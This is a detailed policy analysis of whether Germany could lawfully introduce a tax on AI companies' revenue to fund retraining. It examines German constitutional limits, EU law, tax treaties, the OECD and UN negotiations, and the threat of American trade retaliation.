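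The court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2017) was also concerned about how new taxes affect existing ones. Companies can often deduct a new business tax from their taxable profit. For example, if a profitable German company paid 30 million euros in AI revenue tax, its profit taxes would fall by about 9 million euros. The states and municipalities would bear part of that loss, even if all the new revenue went to the federation. The judges added that a closed list protects citizens from an unmanageable number of taxes.

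The government had called the nuclear fuel tax a consumption tax, which is on the list. The court disagreed because a consumption tax targets private spending, while nuclear fuel is purely a means of production. Private consumers cannot buy it (*Das Scheitern der Kernbrennstoffsteuer*, 2017).

Two of the judges, Peter Huber and Peter Müller, thought the federation could create new types of tax if the Bundesrat agreed. They still considered the nuclear fuel tax void, because the Bundesrat had not consented to it. Their view is not the law, but if it were, an AI revenue tax would be much easier to introduce.

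The legal scholar Moritz Teichmann discusses the danger that a closed list of tax types could leave the state powerless when something unforeseen happens. AI is an obvious example. The court answered that parliament has wide freedom within the listed types and has taxed salt, playing cards, light bulbs and mineral water as consumption. The court had also accepted a new tax on air travel, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review of Air Travel Tax Act unsuccessful* (2014). But flights fit a type already on the list, transaction taxes on motorised transport, and the list has no such entry for digital services.

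Parliament could add one by amending the constitution, which takes two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The coalition won 328 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025 and would need 420. Even with the 85 seats the Greens won, it would be seven votes short.

### The refunds

The court declared the tax void from the beginning and refused to limit the effect to future years. Enerdata expected E.ON to get back about 2.85 billion euros, plus 450 million in interest. RWE had paid 1.7 billion euros in tax and EnBW 1.44 billion.

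Refunds of the nuclear fuel tax did not automatically include interest. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaint seeking payment of interest on unduly paid nuclear fuel tax* (2022) describes an operator that paid 54.7 million euros in July 2016 and got the money back in June 2017. The operator had objected to the tax but had not gone to court, and its demand for 2.7 million euros in interest failed. The tax office had marked the assessment as provisional, which was enough to secure the refund itself.

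An AI revenue tax would carry the same financial risk. If it raised 100 million euros a year and the court declared it void after six years, the government would owe 600 million. If the government had already spent the revenue on retraining, it would have to find the money elsewhere in the budget.

### Which listed type an AI revenue tax could be

According to a 2025 paper on a platform levy by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a tax's type depends on who owes it, what it applies to, how the law calculates it and how the state collects it. The name parliament gives the tax does not decide its type. The main question is whether the tax draws on the same source of economic capacity as a listed tax. The paper did not assign a platform tax to any type because there was no draft to examine.

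The table compares the main candidates for an AI revenue tax.

| Type | Who receives the revenue | Bundesrat consent needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Federation | No | Must be aimed at consumers' spending |
| Transaction tax | States, with some exceptions | Yes, if the states receive the revenue | No money for the federal budget |
| Turnover tax | Federation, states and municipalities | Yes | Traditionally applies to sales in general |
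| Corporation tax | Federation and states | Yes | Raises nothing from companies without taxable profit in Germany |
| Supplementary levy on corporation tax | Federation | No | Same as corporation tax, and the rate must be low |

A consumption tax would suit the federal government best because the government would keep all the revenue and would not need the Bundesrat's consent. A tax on chatbot subscriptions would have some typical features of a consumption tax, since the seller would owe it and could add it to the price, and private customers pay for the service from their income. But consumption taxes have traditionally applied to goods, and a chatbot is a service. The closest precedent may be the electricity tax, which the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in 2004.

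A consumption tax is harder to justify for AI sold to businesses. The court allows consumption taxes on things that companies use in production, provided that the companies can ultimately pass the tax on to consumers through their prices. Unlike nuclear fuel, the same AI model is often available to both companies and private customers, which helps the case for an AI tax. But the more the tax depends on business contracts, the more it resembles a tax on a means of production.

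The government's own aims are the biggest obstacle. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, if parliament clearly wants companies to bear a tax, their ability to pass it on is irrelevant. A tax aimed at companies' actual or presumed profits is a business tax. Koßmann, who examined the EU's plans for a digital tax, identifies two groups to which companies could shift the burden. With a paid AI service, the obvious group is the customers, and the government would have to say openly that they should bear the tax.

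Wildberger instead justified the tax by pointing to the extremely high revenue earned with AI, and his ministry had demanded in 2025 that a platform levy not raise consumer prices. A bill with that aim would probably not qualify as a consumption tax.

Transaction taxes apply to legal dealings such as buying land or taking out insurance, and a contract for AI services might qualify. Under Article 106, the federation receives the revenue from only certain transaction taxes, including those on insurance and motor vehicles, and the states receive the rest. The federation could still pass a law creating such a tax if the country needed a uniform rule, but it would receive no revenue from the tax to spend on retraining.

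Germany's federal tax on online slot games, whose revenue goes to the states, is a precedent for taxing an online business this way. In November 2025 the highest German tax court, the Bundesfinanzhof (2025), was not convinced that the federation lacked the power to introduce the tax.

A turnover tax may be the closest match for a tax on AI sales. The court defines the listed types by traditional German tax law, and until 1968 Germany taxed companies' gross turnover at each stage of production without deducting the tax paid earlier. A tax on gross AI revenue would work similarly. But the old tax covered sales in general, and it is uncertain whether the court would accept a turnover tax on a single kind of service. If it did, the federation would have to share the revenue.

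### Taxes on profit and the supplementary levy

The federation can change corporation tax without creating a new type of tax, but it must treat comparable companies equally. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026) confirm that the excess-profits tax the SPD group discussed would face the same test under Articles 105 and 106.

Article 106 also allows a supplementary levy on income and corporation tax, such as the solidarity surcharge. Such a levy requires additional federal spending on a defined task, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Rechtssatzverfassungsbeschwerde gegen SolZG 1995 erfolglos* (2025). The court leaves parliament considerable room to judge whether the need exists. A large federal retraining programme could plausibly qualify, but the government would have to end or adjust the levy once the need had clearly ended.

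The rate of a surcharge is a bigger problem than its purpose. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages cite legal scholars who consider it permissible to set a surcharge at 5.5, 7.5 or at most 10 percent of the underlying tax. At the 15 percent corporation tax rate, Microsoft's reported German profit of 660 million dollars would produce about 99 million dollars in tax. A new surcharge of 5.5 percent would add only 5.4 million. The surcharge would probably also have to apply to companies with no connection to AI, because limiting it to AI companies would require a convincing reason for treating them differently.

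### The special levy

A special levy avoids Article 106 because it is not a tax. The federation needs only a power to legislate on the subject, and for retraining it could probably use its power over employment services and unemployment insurance. Weimer's choice of the word "levy" leaves this route open for the platforms too. But because a special levy bypasses the tax rules and the general budget, the Constitutional Court has set strict conditions:

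- The law must have a purpose beyond raising money.
- The payers must form a homogeneous group, with shared interests or features that distinguish them from everyone else.
- The group must have a special responsibility for the task, and be evidently closer to it than any other group or taxpayers in general.
- The money must benefit the group, at least indirectly.
- The government must document the levy fully in the budget papers and regularly review whether it is still justified.

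The film levy meets these conditions. Cinemas, video companies and television broadcasters pay it to support German film. *FFG Film Levy Consistent With Constitution* (Zur, 2014) summarises the January 2014 ruling that upheld it. The three kinds of company compete with one another, but the court considered them one group because they all sell films to audiences and have an interest in the success of German cinema. Parliament could leave out companies that sell film music or merchandise, since they benefit only indirectly.

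A special levy can also apply to foreign companies, as the film levy does to streaming services based abroad. According to eco, the EU's judges rejected a challenge by Netflix as inadmissible because the company had not shown that the rule itself affected it directly enough. Netflix could still contest individual payment demands in the national courts.

### Whether retraining could justify a special levy

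AI developers might count as a homogeneous group because they sell similar products and share an interest in the market for them. Including cloud companies that resell AI models and software firms that build AI into office programs would make the group less uniform, but under the film ruling, differences and competition within a group do not rule out a levy.

It is harder to show that AI developers are responsible for retraining. Supporters could argue that the companies cause the cost and should pay it, as polluters pay for environmental damage. Testbiotech (2017), a group critical of genetic engineering, made a similar case for charging biotechnology companies to fund research into the risks of their products. But when an insurer replaces claims staff with AI, the insurer, not the AI company, decides to dismiss them and keeps at least part of the saving. Employers and employees also already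 fund retraining through Germany's unemployment insurance. It would be difficult to show that AI companies are evidently closer to the task than employers are.

Wildberger's plan would also be hard to reconcile with the condition that the money must benefit the payers. He wanted to move people into skilled trades or care, which would do little for OpenAI or Google. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that an indirect benefit can be enough and that other people may benefit as well. Courses in using AI at work would therefore have a better chance, because they could create more customers for AI companies, but they would not train a claims handler to become a nurse.

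A levy on employers would be easier to justify under the constitution. In 1980 the Constitutional Court accepted that employers as a group could be made to pay for apprenticeships, because training apprentices was traditionally their responsibility. It nevertheless struck down the law because the Bundesrat had not consented. The same reasoning could support a retraining levy on employers, but mid-sized companies would then have to pay, whereas Wildberger had called for a tax on the revenue of AI companies.

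### Why a tax is hard to tie to retraining

Under German budget law, all revenue normally goes toward covering all spending. Parliament can make an exception by law or in the budget, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages see no constitutional problem as long as most state revenue remains available for any purpose. Germany has linked energy taxes to pension spending since 1999. An AI revenue tax earmarked for retraining would therefore be possible if it matched a type of tax in Article 106.

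Such a link would not guarantee more money for retraining. A later parliament could repeal it. The finance minister could also spend 100 million euros from the tax on retraining but cut the 100 million that the budget already provided, leaving total spending unchanged.

Tying the tax very closely to retraining would create a legal risk. If the law based the tax on the cost of retraining and charged it to the companies deemed responsible, the court could treat it as a special levy, whatever parliament called it, and Wildberger's plan would probably fail the conditions for such a levy. An ordinary tax with a separate promise to spend an equivalent sum on retraining would be safer, but it would not guarantee workers that the funding will continue.

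### The EU ban on a second VAT

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the nuclear fuel tax in June 2015, two years before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck it down. An AI revenue tax would also have to satisfy both courts.

Article 401 of the EU's VAT Directive lets member states introduce other taxes and charges only if these do not have the character of a turnover tax. The Court of Justice interprets this narrowly. It forbids a tax only if it has all four essential features of VAT:

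- It applies generally to sales of goods and services.
- The amount is proportional to the price.
- It applies at every stage of production and distribution.
- Businesses deduct the tax paid at earlier stages, so that the final consumer bears it.

In *Vodafone Magyarország* (C-75/18), the court ruled in March 2020 that Article 401 did not prohibit a Hungarian tax on telecommunications companies' turnover, because Hungary did not charge the tax at each stage of production and distribution and companies could not deduct tax paid at earlier stages.

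A 3 percent tax on AI sales should therefore comply with Article 401. Even if resellers could deduct what they paid AI developers, as under the Austrian model, the tax would cover only one kind of service and so lack the general scope of VAT. Germany could probably also classify it as a turnover tax under its own constitution without breaching Article 401, because the EU test depends on how the tax works, not on its national name.

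The levy on value added that Cornelißen prefers looks more like VAT, because it would apply to almost every business. In 2006, the Court of Justice upheld Italy's regional tax on companies' net value of production in *Banca popolare di Cremona* (C-475/03). Companies calculated the tax from their accounts for a whole period, so it was not proportional to the price of each sale, and the law was not designed to pass it on to consumers. Germany could rely on that ruling to defend a levy with the same features.

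### Thresholds that mainly affect foreign companies

An AI revenue tax with a high threshold would apply mostly to American groups, many of which sell to German customers through Irish subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries are EU companies, and Germany may not discriminate against them because of where they are based. A company selling directly from the United States does not have the same protection under the EU treaties.

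The Hungarian cases show how far a government can go in taxing higher turnover at higher rates. Hungary taxed retailers' turnover in bands from 2010 to 2012. The first 500 million forints were exempt, and the rates then rose from 0.1 percent to 2.5 percent on turnover above 100 billion. A shop with turnover of 1 billion forints owed 0.05 percent of it, while a chain with 200 billion owed about 1.4 percent. Foreign chains such as Tesco paid most of the tax. Many of their Hungarian competitors were franchises made up of separate small companies, which stayed in the lower bands.

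The Court of Justice accepted these bands in *Tesco-Global Áruházak* (C-323/18) and similar ones for telecommunications in *Vodafone*. It held that turnover is a neutral criterion and a relevant sign of a company's ability to pay, and that the bands were not discriminatory just because the largest companies happened to be foreign-owned.

Germany could therefore probably exempt small sellers of AI, even if most sellers above the threshold were foreign. It is less certain that Germany could base the threshold on a group's worldwide revenue. Suppose an independent German company and the Irish subsidiary of an American group each sell AI services worth 60 million euros in Germany. With a worldwide threshold of 750 million euros and a 3 percent rate, the German company would owe nothing and the Irish subsidiary would owe 1.8 million euros.

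The Irish company could cite *Hervis* (C-385/12), a 2014 ruling on the same Hungarian retail tax. Hungary added up the turnover of all companies in a group before applying the tax bands, which pushed a subsidiary with modest sales into a high band. The Court of Justice held that this could be indirect discrimination if most companies in the top band belonged to groups based in other member states. Germany could reply that its threshold also covers German groups such as SAP, and that a large group can afford to pay more than a small company. *Vodafone* and *Tesco* support the second argument. However, they concerned the turnover of companies established in Hungary, so they do not settle whether worldwide group revenue is an acceptable test for services sold from abroad.

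The rules for collecting the tax must also be fair. In *Google Ireland* (C-482/18), the court allowed Hungary to require foreign advertising companies to register for its advertising tax. But it rejected the fines for not registering, which tripled each day and reached 1 billion forints (about 3.1 million euros) within days, while domestic companies faced far lower fines. The judgment therefore permits a registration duty for foreign AI companies, but it does not approve every threshold or rate, because the court did not rule on the tax rates in that case.

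### Whether an exemption is state aid

The European Commission instead argued that the lower rates for smaller companies under progressive turnover taxes were state aid, meaning a subsidy that favours selected businesses. It objected to Hungary's advertising tax, whose top rate was originally 50 percent, and to a Polish retail tax with rates of 0.8 and 1.4 percent and a monthly exemption of 17 million zlotys.

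The Commission lost both cases in March 2021 (C-596/19 P on Hungary and C-562/19 P on Poland). The Court of Justice held that member states may set progressive tax rates based on turnover, even though turnover does not measure profit. Such rates are part of the normal tax system, so a small company that pays less does not receive a subsidy.

The Hungarian ruling also covered relief for companies that had made no profit in 2013. They could deduct half of their earlier losses from the tax base in the first year, and the court did not regard this as state aid. Germany might therefore be able to give loss-making AI companies some relief, as Britain does in its digital services tax.

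The court made an exception for taxes whose rules are manifestly discriminatory and designed to get around the ban on state aid. This is unlikely to cover a general exemption for small companies, but it could cover a threshold set just above SAP's revenue solely to spare SAP. If the Commission successfully challenged such a threshold, Germany might have to recover the unpaid tax from SAP.

State aid rules would also matter if Germany reserved the revenue for grants to particular companies. In *Vodafone* and *Tesco*, the court held that a company cannot normally avoid a tax by arguing that someone else's exemption is illegal aid. It may be able to if the law requires the revenue to finance the aid and the revenue directly affects the amount of aid. Retraining grants open to all employers would probably not be aid to selected companies, but payments reserved for German AI developers might be.

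A government can lose years of revenue even if it eventually wins. Poland's retail tax became law in 2016, but the government suspended it after the Commission intervened and did not begin collecting it until January 2021.

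## Tax treaties and the stalled global agreement on digital companies

Even if a German AI revenue tax complied with the constitution and EU law, it could still conflict with Germany's tax treaties. Countries sign double taxation treaties so that a company active in two of them does not pay full tax twice on the same income. A treaty determines which country may tax a given kind of income. If both may, the company's home country must exempt the income or subtract the foreign tax from its own (a credit).

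### The German-American treaty

Article 2 of Germany's tax treaty with the United States lists the taxes it covers, which for Germany are income tax, corporation tax, trade tax and capital tax, according to the text in German Missions in the United States' *Double Taxation*. The treaty also covers any "identical or substantially similar taxes" that either country later introduces alongside or in place of the listed ones. VAT is not on the list, so the treaty does not restrict it.

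Under Article 7, Germany may tax an American company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment in Germany, and then only the profits attributable to that establishment. A German subsidiary does not by itself count as a permanent establishment of its American parent.

Germany cannot get around its tax treaty with the United States by rewriting its corporation tax law to reach a Californian AI company that sells directly to Germans, because the treaty would cover the new law too. If a company sells through Dublin, Germany's treaty with Ireland applies instead, and it has the same basic rule. The European Commission's 2018 plan to tax profits through a "significant digital presence" faced the same limit.

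The Bundestag could pass a law that contradicts a treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the constitution allows this, but Germany would still be violating its agreement with the other country.

### Whether treaties cover a tax on revenue

Governments avoid the problem by taxing revenue. If a digital services tax is not a tax on income, Article 7 does not apply to it, and a country can charge it to companies that have no permanent establishment there.

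Opponents call such taxes income taxes in disguise. Governments introduced them because they could not tax the profits of foreign technology companies, and the Commission presented its version as a stopgap until those profits could be taxed. This makes them sound like taxes "in place of" an existing one. A tax can also be an income tax even if it allows no deductions. For example, many countries take a flat percentage of the royalties and interest that their residents pay to foreigners, and treaties treat this as a tax on the recipient's income.

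The defenders can reply that a tax on royalties is usually a simplified way of collecting income tax, whereas a digital services tax applies alongside corporation tax, and companies owe it even when they make a loss. They have the better argument about the German-American treaty, because a flat 3 percent charge on sales, regardless of costs, is not very similar to any of the four German taxes in Article 2.

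The argument gets weaker if the tax depends on profit, so it would be risky to copy Britain's alternative calculation, which lowers the bill for companies with low profit margins. How the government justifies the tax also matters. Wildberger said that companies should pay tax where they create value, which is how governments justify taxes on profit. Germany would be safer calling the tax a charge on customers' spending, which would also help it qualify as a consumption tax under the constitution.

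If the United States disputed Germany's reading, Article 1 would require the two governments to settle the question only through the treaty's procedure, which the US Treasury and the German finance ministry run. A company could meanwhile challenge its tax bill in a German court.

### The missing credit

The United States generally gives credits only for foreign taxes on income. An American company would therefore probably have to deduct a German AI revenue tax outside the treaty as an ordinary business cost, which would save it less than a credit. The table shows the difference for a profitable company that owes Germany 3 million euros and pays the American corporate tax rate of 21 percent.

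| | Credit | Deduction only |
|---|---|---|
| German AI revenue tax | €3 million | €3 million |
| Reduction in American tax | €3 million | €0.63 million |
| Net cost to the company | €0 | €2.37 million |

With a credit, the American treasury would effectively pay the German tax, as long as the company owed enough American tax to use the credit. Without a credit, the company would bear most of the cost or pass it on to its customers. An Irish subsidiary that deducted the 3 million euros from profits taxed at 15 percent would save even less, 450,000 euros.

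If Germany tries to avoid Article 7 by insisting that the tax is not an income tax, it cannot convincingly object when the United States refuses a credit for the same reason.

### Pillar One

Only an agreement among many countries could both let customers' home countries tax a share of a company's profits and prevent double taxation. In OECD talks in October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed in principle on such a plan, Pillar One. Its main part, Amount A, would have applied to multinationals with annual revenue above 20 billion euros and a profit margin above 10 percent. The revenue threshold could have fallen to 10 billion euros after a seven-year review period, according to Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*.

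The agreement would have let customers' countries tax a quarter of the profit above the 10 percent margin, divided among them in proportion to sales. For a group with worldwide revenue *R*, profit *P* and German sales *S*, Germany would have been able to tax 0.25 × (*P* − 0.10*R*) × *S*/*R* of the profit.

The table applies this to three hypothetical groups that each make 4 percent of their sales in Germany, and uses a German profit tax rate of 30 percent. It leaves out a rule that would have reduced Germany's share if a group already reported substantial profit there.

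| | Very profitable group | Moderately profitable group | Loss-making AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | €100 billion | €100 billion | €60 billion |
| Profit or loss | €30 billion | €15 billion | −€2 billion |
| Profit above the 10% margin | €20 billion | €5 billion | none |
| A quarter of that | €5 billion | €1.25 billion | none |
| Germany's part (4%) | €200 million | €50 million | none |
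| German tax under Pillar One | €60 million | €15 million | €0 |
| A 3% tax on all German sales | €120 million | €120 million | €72 million |

Pillar One would have raised more than a 3 percent revenue tax on the same sales only if the group's profit margin was above 50 percent. But Pillar One would have counted all of a group's sales, including hardware, while an AI revenue tax would count only AI services. If AI services made up a quarter of the first group's German sales, the revenue tax would raise 30 million euros, half as much as Pillar One.

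A loss-making AI company would owe nothing under Pillar One, however large its sales. Anthropic, for example, would soon have passed the size threshold but made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The plan was suited to the technology groups of 2021, which had very high profits and little presence in their customers' countries. Until AI developers became very profitable, it would raise nothing from them for the retraining that Wildberger wants to fund from AI revenue.

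Germany would also have given up some tax, since the formula applied to its own most profitable groups as well. The United States had more at stake, because American groups would generate about 70 percent of the reallocated profits, according to an estimate by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that Tax Foundation reports. But the committee put the likely loss of American tax revenue at 1.4 billion dollars in a single year. That is too little to explain years of American resistance, so the United States probably objected more to the principle of letting other countries tax American companies.

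### How the convention stalled

In return for the United States accepting Pillar One, governments that wanted a share of the profits would have to give up their national digital taxes. The OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2023) lists preventing the spread of digital services taxes "and relevant similar measures" among the aims. An AI revenue tax that applied mainly to large foreign groups would probably have counted as a similar measure.

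The OECD published the text of a multilateral convention on 11 October 2023. It would have banned new digital services taxes and required countries to abolish specified existing ones, according to Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention*. Countries could not yet sign it, because Brazil, Colombia and India still disagreed with some of its provisions.

US ratification was the larger obstacle. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and other governments were reluctant to finalise a deal that the United States might never join, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States withdrew from Pillar One, which effectively ended the negotiations.

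The withdrawal removed the main reason for European countries to abolish their digital taxes and a reason for Germany not to introduce one. The 2021 deal's temporary freeze on new national digital taxes has lapsed, so Germany could tax AI revenue without breaking any commitment under that deal.

### The minimum tax and the American exemption

The other half of the 2021 deal, Pillar Two, is a global minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large groups. Many countries, including Germany, turned it into national law. Originally, if one country taxed a group's profits at less than 15 percent, other countries could collect the difference. For example, if an American group made a profit of 1 billion euros in a country that taxed it at 5 percent, the shortfall would be 100 million euros, ignoring allowances for staff and buildings. If neither that country nor the United States collected it,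 Germany and other countries where the group operated could.

On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced a "side-by-side" arrangement that effectively exempts American companies from most of the Pillar Two rules, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Germany can therefore no longer expect to collect the missing 100 million euros in the example.

The country where the profit arises can still charge the minimum tax itself through a domestic top-up tax. These taxes remain relevant to American multinationals, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives* (2026). The Irish subsidiaries of American groups therefore still pay 15 percent to Ireland.

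The minimum tax under Pillar Two makes moving profits to a low-tax country less attractive, but it does not give a country tax revenue simply because a company's customers live there, so it cannot replace Pillar One. The coalition agreement's promise to keep the minimum tax therefore does little to meet Wildberger's demand that companies pay tax in Germany on the value they create there.

### The new OECD talks

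The countries in the OECD talks agreed to a new dialogue that takes account of what went wrong before, according to Miller & Chevalier. They have not tried to revive the convention. In May 2026 the G7 finance ministers, including Germany's, said they expected a progress report by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). The report is supposed to establish a "shared understanding" of the problems the digital economy poses for the tax system, which is a modest goal given that the governments had agreed on a formula five years earlier.

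The United States questions whether the existing rules are inadequate. In June, Rebecca Burch, the US Treasury official responsible for international tax, said countries must examine the evidence before deciding. She also said it would be a mistake to add AI to the talks now because it would slow work on the current issues, according to the June edition of EY's report. Pillar One was based on a group's total profit, so it would have covered AI companies without needing to define AI. A plan limited to certain digital services might leave AI companies out.

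At the end of October the participating countries asked the OECD to draw up a plan for continuing the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Germany, Belgium, Poland and the Czech Republic have shown interest in digital services taxes but prefer a global solution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Voice at UN Tax Talks Grows Despite US Hostility*. Germany is unlikely to get a usable agreement soon, and waiting for one means having no digital services tax while the talks continue.

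### The United Nations convention

Some EU governments have begun looking to the United Nations instead. The African Group, a bloc of 54 states led by Nigeria, started the UN process in 2022 because developing countries felt that the OECD had ignored their interests. Negotiators are working on a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. They are meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026 and plan three more sessions before submitting the texts to the General Assembly in September 2027, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026).

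The services protocol is meant to let countries tax income from services supplied from abroad, which existing treaties often prevent, as the tax news site Regfollower (2026) explains. European and African delegates had each circulated a draft, but neither had enough support. In August, the negotiators discussed a third version that differs significantly from both, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*.

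Germany is taking part in the UN talks but wants to protect its existing treaties. In February it joined France, Canada and others in rejecting a protocol that would automatically override them. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Treaty Override Issue Has Nations Squaring Off in UN Talks* (2026) reports their argument that an override would upset the balance of concessions in each treaty. They want to adapt each treaty in talks with the partner country. Several other states favour requiring countries to renegotiate their treaties to fit the convention.

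Germany and China also want the convention itself to include a pledge to avoid double taxation, according to *China, Germany Seek To Avoid Double Tax In UN Tax Treaty* (Pinner, 2026). Germany is most enthusiastic about the protocol on disputes. Its *Submission to the United Nations Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on the Framework Convention* (2025) "strongly supports" such an agreement because it would give companies and tax offices more legal certainty. These priorities suit an exporting country with many tax treaties, whose companies benefit when foreign governments cannot easily tax them.

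In Nairobi, Ireland spoke for all 27 EU member states. It called for optional protocols and said that only states that explicitly agreed should have to change their existing commitments, according to *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account of the talks by the campaign group Tax Justice Network. Under those terms, Ireland could stay out of the services protocol and keep its treaty with Germany as it is. The United States has said that it will reject the convention. If both countries stayed out, the protocol would not help Germany tax the AI services that matter most, which are sold from those two countries.

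Countries can already write a similar rule into their treaties. Article 12B of the UN's model treaty allows the customer's country to tax payments for automated digital services. Regfollower reports that participants at a meeting of the UN's tax committee suggested updating the definition of these services for AI, because services that use AI involve people to varying degrees. The current definition does not deal well with this range, from chatbot answers that need no employee to AI-drafted reports that a tax adviser might check.

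Germany does not appear to be moving in this direction. On 3 July 2026, the finance ministry revised its starting position for treaty negotiations for the first time since 2013. According to WTS's *Tax Weekly #23* (2026), the new version mainly adopts provisions of the OECD's 2017 model treaty. That model has no equivalent of Article 12B and still ties the taxation of business profits to a permanent establishment.

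## American trade retaliation against digital taxes

The United States could answer a German AI revenue tax with tariffs on German exports. American governments under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden have opposed digital services taxes since France introduced one in 2019. Their main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the government judges unfair to American commerce.

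### How a Section 301 case works

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which belongs to the president's executive office, both investigates and decides. Congress does not vote on the result. A case has four main steps:

1. USTR opens an investigation, on its own initiative or at a company's request, and asks the foreign government for consultations.
2. It collects written comments and usually holds a hearing.
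3. It decides, normally within 12 months, whether the practice justifies a response.
4. It proposes tariffs on goods, or fees and restrictions on services, and invites comments before they take effect.

The practice must burden or restrict American commerce and be either "unreasonable" or "discriminatory", as Regfollower explains. Discrimination includes treating American companies worse than domestic ones or those of other countries. "Unreasonable" is much broader and covers anything unfair and inequitable, even if it violates no international agreement.

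USTR's current case against the EU and 15 other economies over excess industrial capacity suggests how long a case against a German AI revenue tax might take. USTR opened it on 11 March 2026 and held hearings in early May, according to EY's *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity* (2026). It announced its findings in late November, and duties could begin in January, according to Almazora's *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (2026). That would be about ten months after the case opened. USTR does not have to wait for a tax to become law, so it could finish such a case before Germany received the first payment.

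### The cases against France and six other countries

In December 2019, USTR concluded that France's digital services tax discriminated against American companies. The French law does not mention nationality. USTR based its finding on the choice of services to tax, in which American companies were strong, on revenue thresholds that few French companies reached, and on statements by French politicians calling the measure a "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

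USTR also found the tax unreasonable because France had applied it retroactively, charged it on revenue instead of income, and extended it to companies with no permanent establishment in France. Germany could avoid retroactive taxation, but the other two features are central to a revenue tax on foreign AI companies.

USTR first proposed duties of up to 100 percent on French goods worth 2.4 billion dollars, including champagne and cheese. In July 2020 it settled on a 25 percent duty on goods worth 1.3 billion dollars, mainly cosmetics, soap and handbags. The duty would have raised about 325 million dollars a year, but USTR delayed it for six months and then suspended it in January 2021, before collecting anything.

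In June 2020 USTR opened cases on digital taxes that 10 trading partners had adopted or were considering (Fortnam, 2020, *USTR announces new investigations into digital services taxes*). It ruled against Austria, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, India and Turkey in January 2021, and closed the other four cases because those partners had no tax in force. In June 2021 the Biden administration announced tariffs of 25 percent on selected goods from the six countries and suspended them the same day. The table shows the European Union members and the United Kingdom.

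| | Goods selected (million dollars) | Duty per year at 25% (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 887 | 222 |
| Italy | 386 | 97 |
| Spain | 323 | 81 |
| Austria | 65 | 16 |

The duties were modest. Austria's tax raised 80 million euros in 2021, more than the duties would have cost the country even if they had taken effect and Austria had paid all of them.

In October 2021, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain promised to give up their digital taxes once Pillar One took effect, and the United States agreed to drop its planned tariffs. That agreement ended when Pillar One did, and ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, now wants the United States to bring a much wider case against foreign digital rules.

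### Canada's repeal

Canada's 3 percent digital services tax became law in June 2024 and applied to revenue from 2022 onwards, so American companies faced a bill of roughly 2 billion dollars when the first payment fell due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax on 27 June. On the evening of 29 June, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed.

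Trump got Canada to drop its digital services tax without opening a Section 301 case or naming a tariff rate. Germany depends less on the American market, which takes about a tenth of its goods exports, compared with about three quarters of Canada's. The European Commission also negotiates trade on Germany's behalf, so Trump could not threaten to end talks with Berlin alone.

The concession did not end the trade dispute either. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent, and in October he broke off the talks again over a television advertisement. A government that repeals a tax under pressure gives up the revenue and may still face new grievances.

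### The 2025 memorandum and the EU-US joint statement

On 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum on what he called overseas extortion of American companies. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to renew its cases against Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Britain and Turkey, and to consider new ones against other countries with discriminatory digital taxes. Germany had no such tax and did not appear on the list.

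The EU was meanwhile trying to negotiate lower tariffs. In July the Commission dropped a digital levy from its list of possible revenue sources for the EU budget, apparently to help those talks, according to heise online's *Success for Trump*. It had suggested the levy two months earlier.

The EU-US joint statement of 21 August 2025 capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent. The two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU also ruled out network usage fees, which telecoms companies want to charge large online services for their traffic.

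The statement does not mention digital services taxes, so the EU can argue that it never promised to abandon them. The United States can argue that they are among the unjustified barriers the EU promised to address. An AI revenue tax is not a customs duty if German sellers owe it too, but a tax on foreign sellers alone would be close to one.

Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations, which he said were all designed to harm American technology. In December 2025, USTR also threatened fees or restrictions on European services in the United States. The companies it named as possible targets included Mistral and the German companies SAP, Siemens and DHL.

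### The 100 percent threat

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a tariff of 100 percent on "any and all Goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. He singled out European countries and said the tariff would override existing trade deals, according to ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026). The EU had completed its side of the 15 percent deal only the month before. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would respond "swiftly and decisively" and that digital services taxes applied to all large companies regardless of origin.

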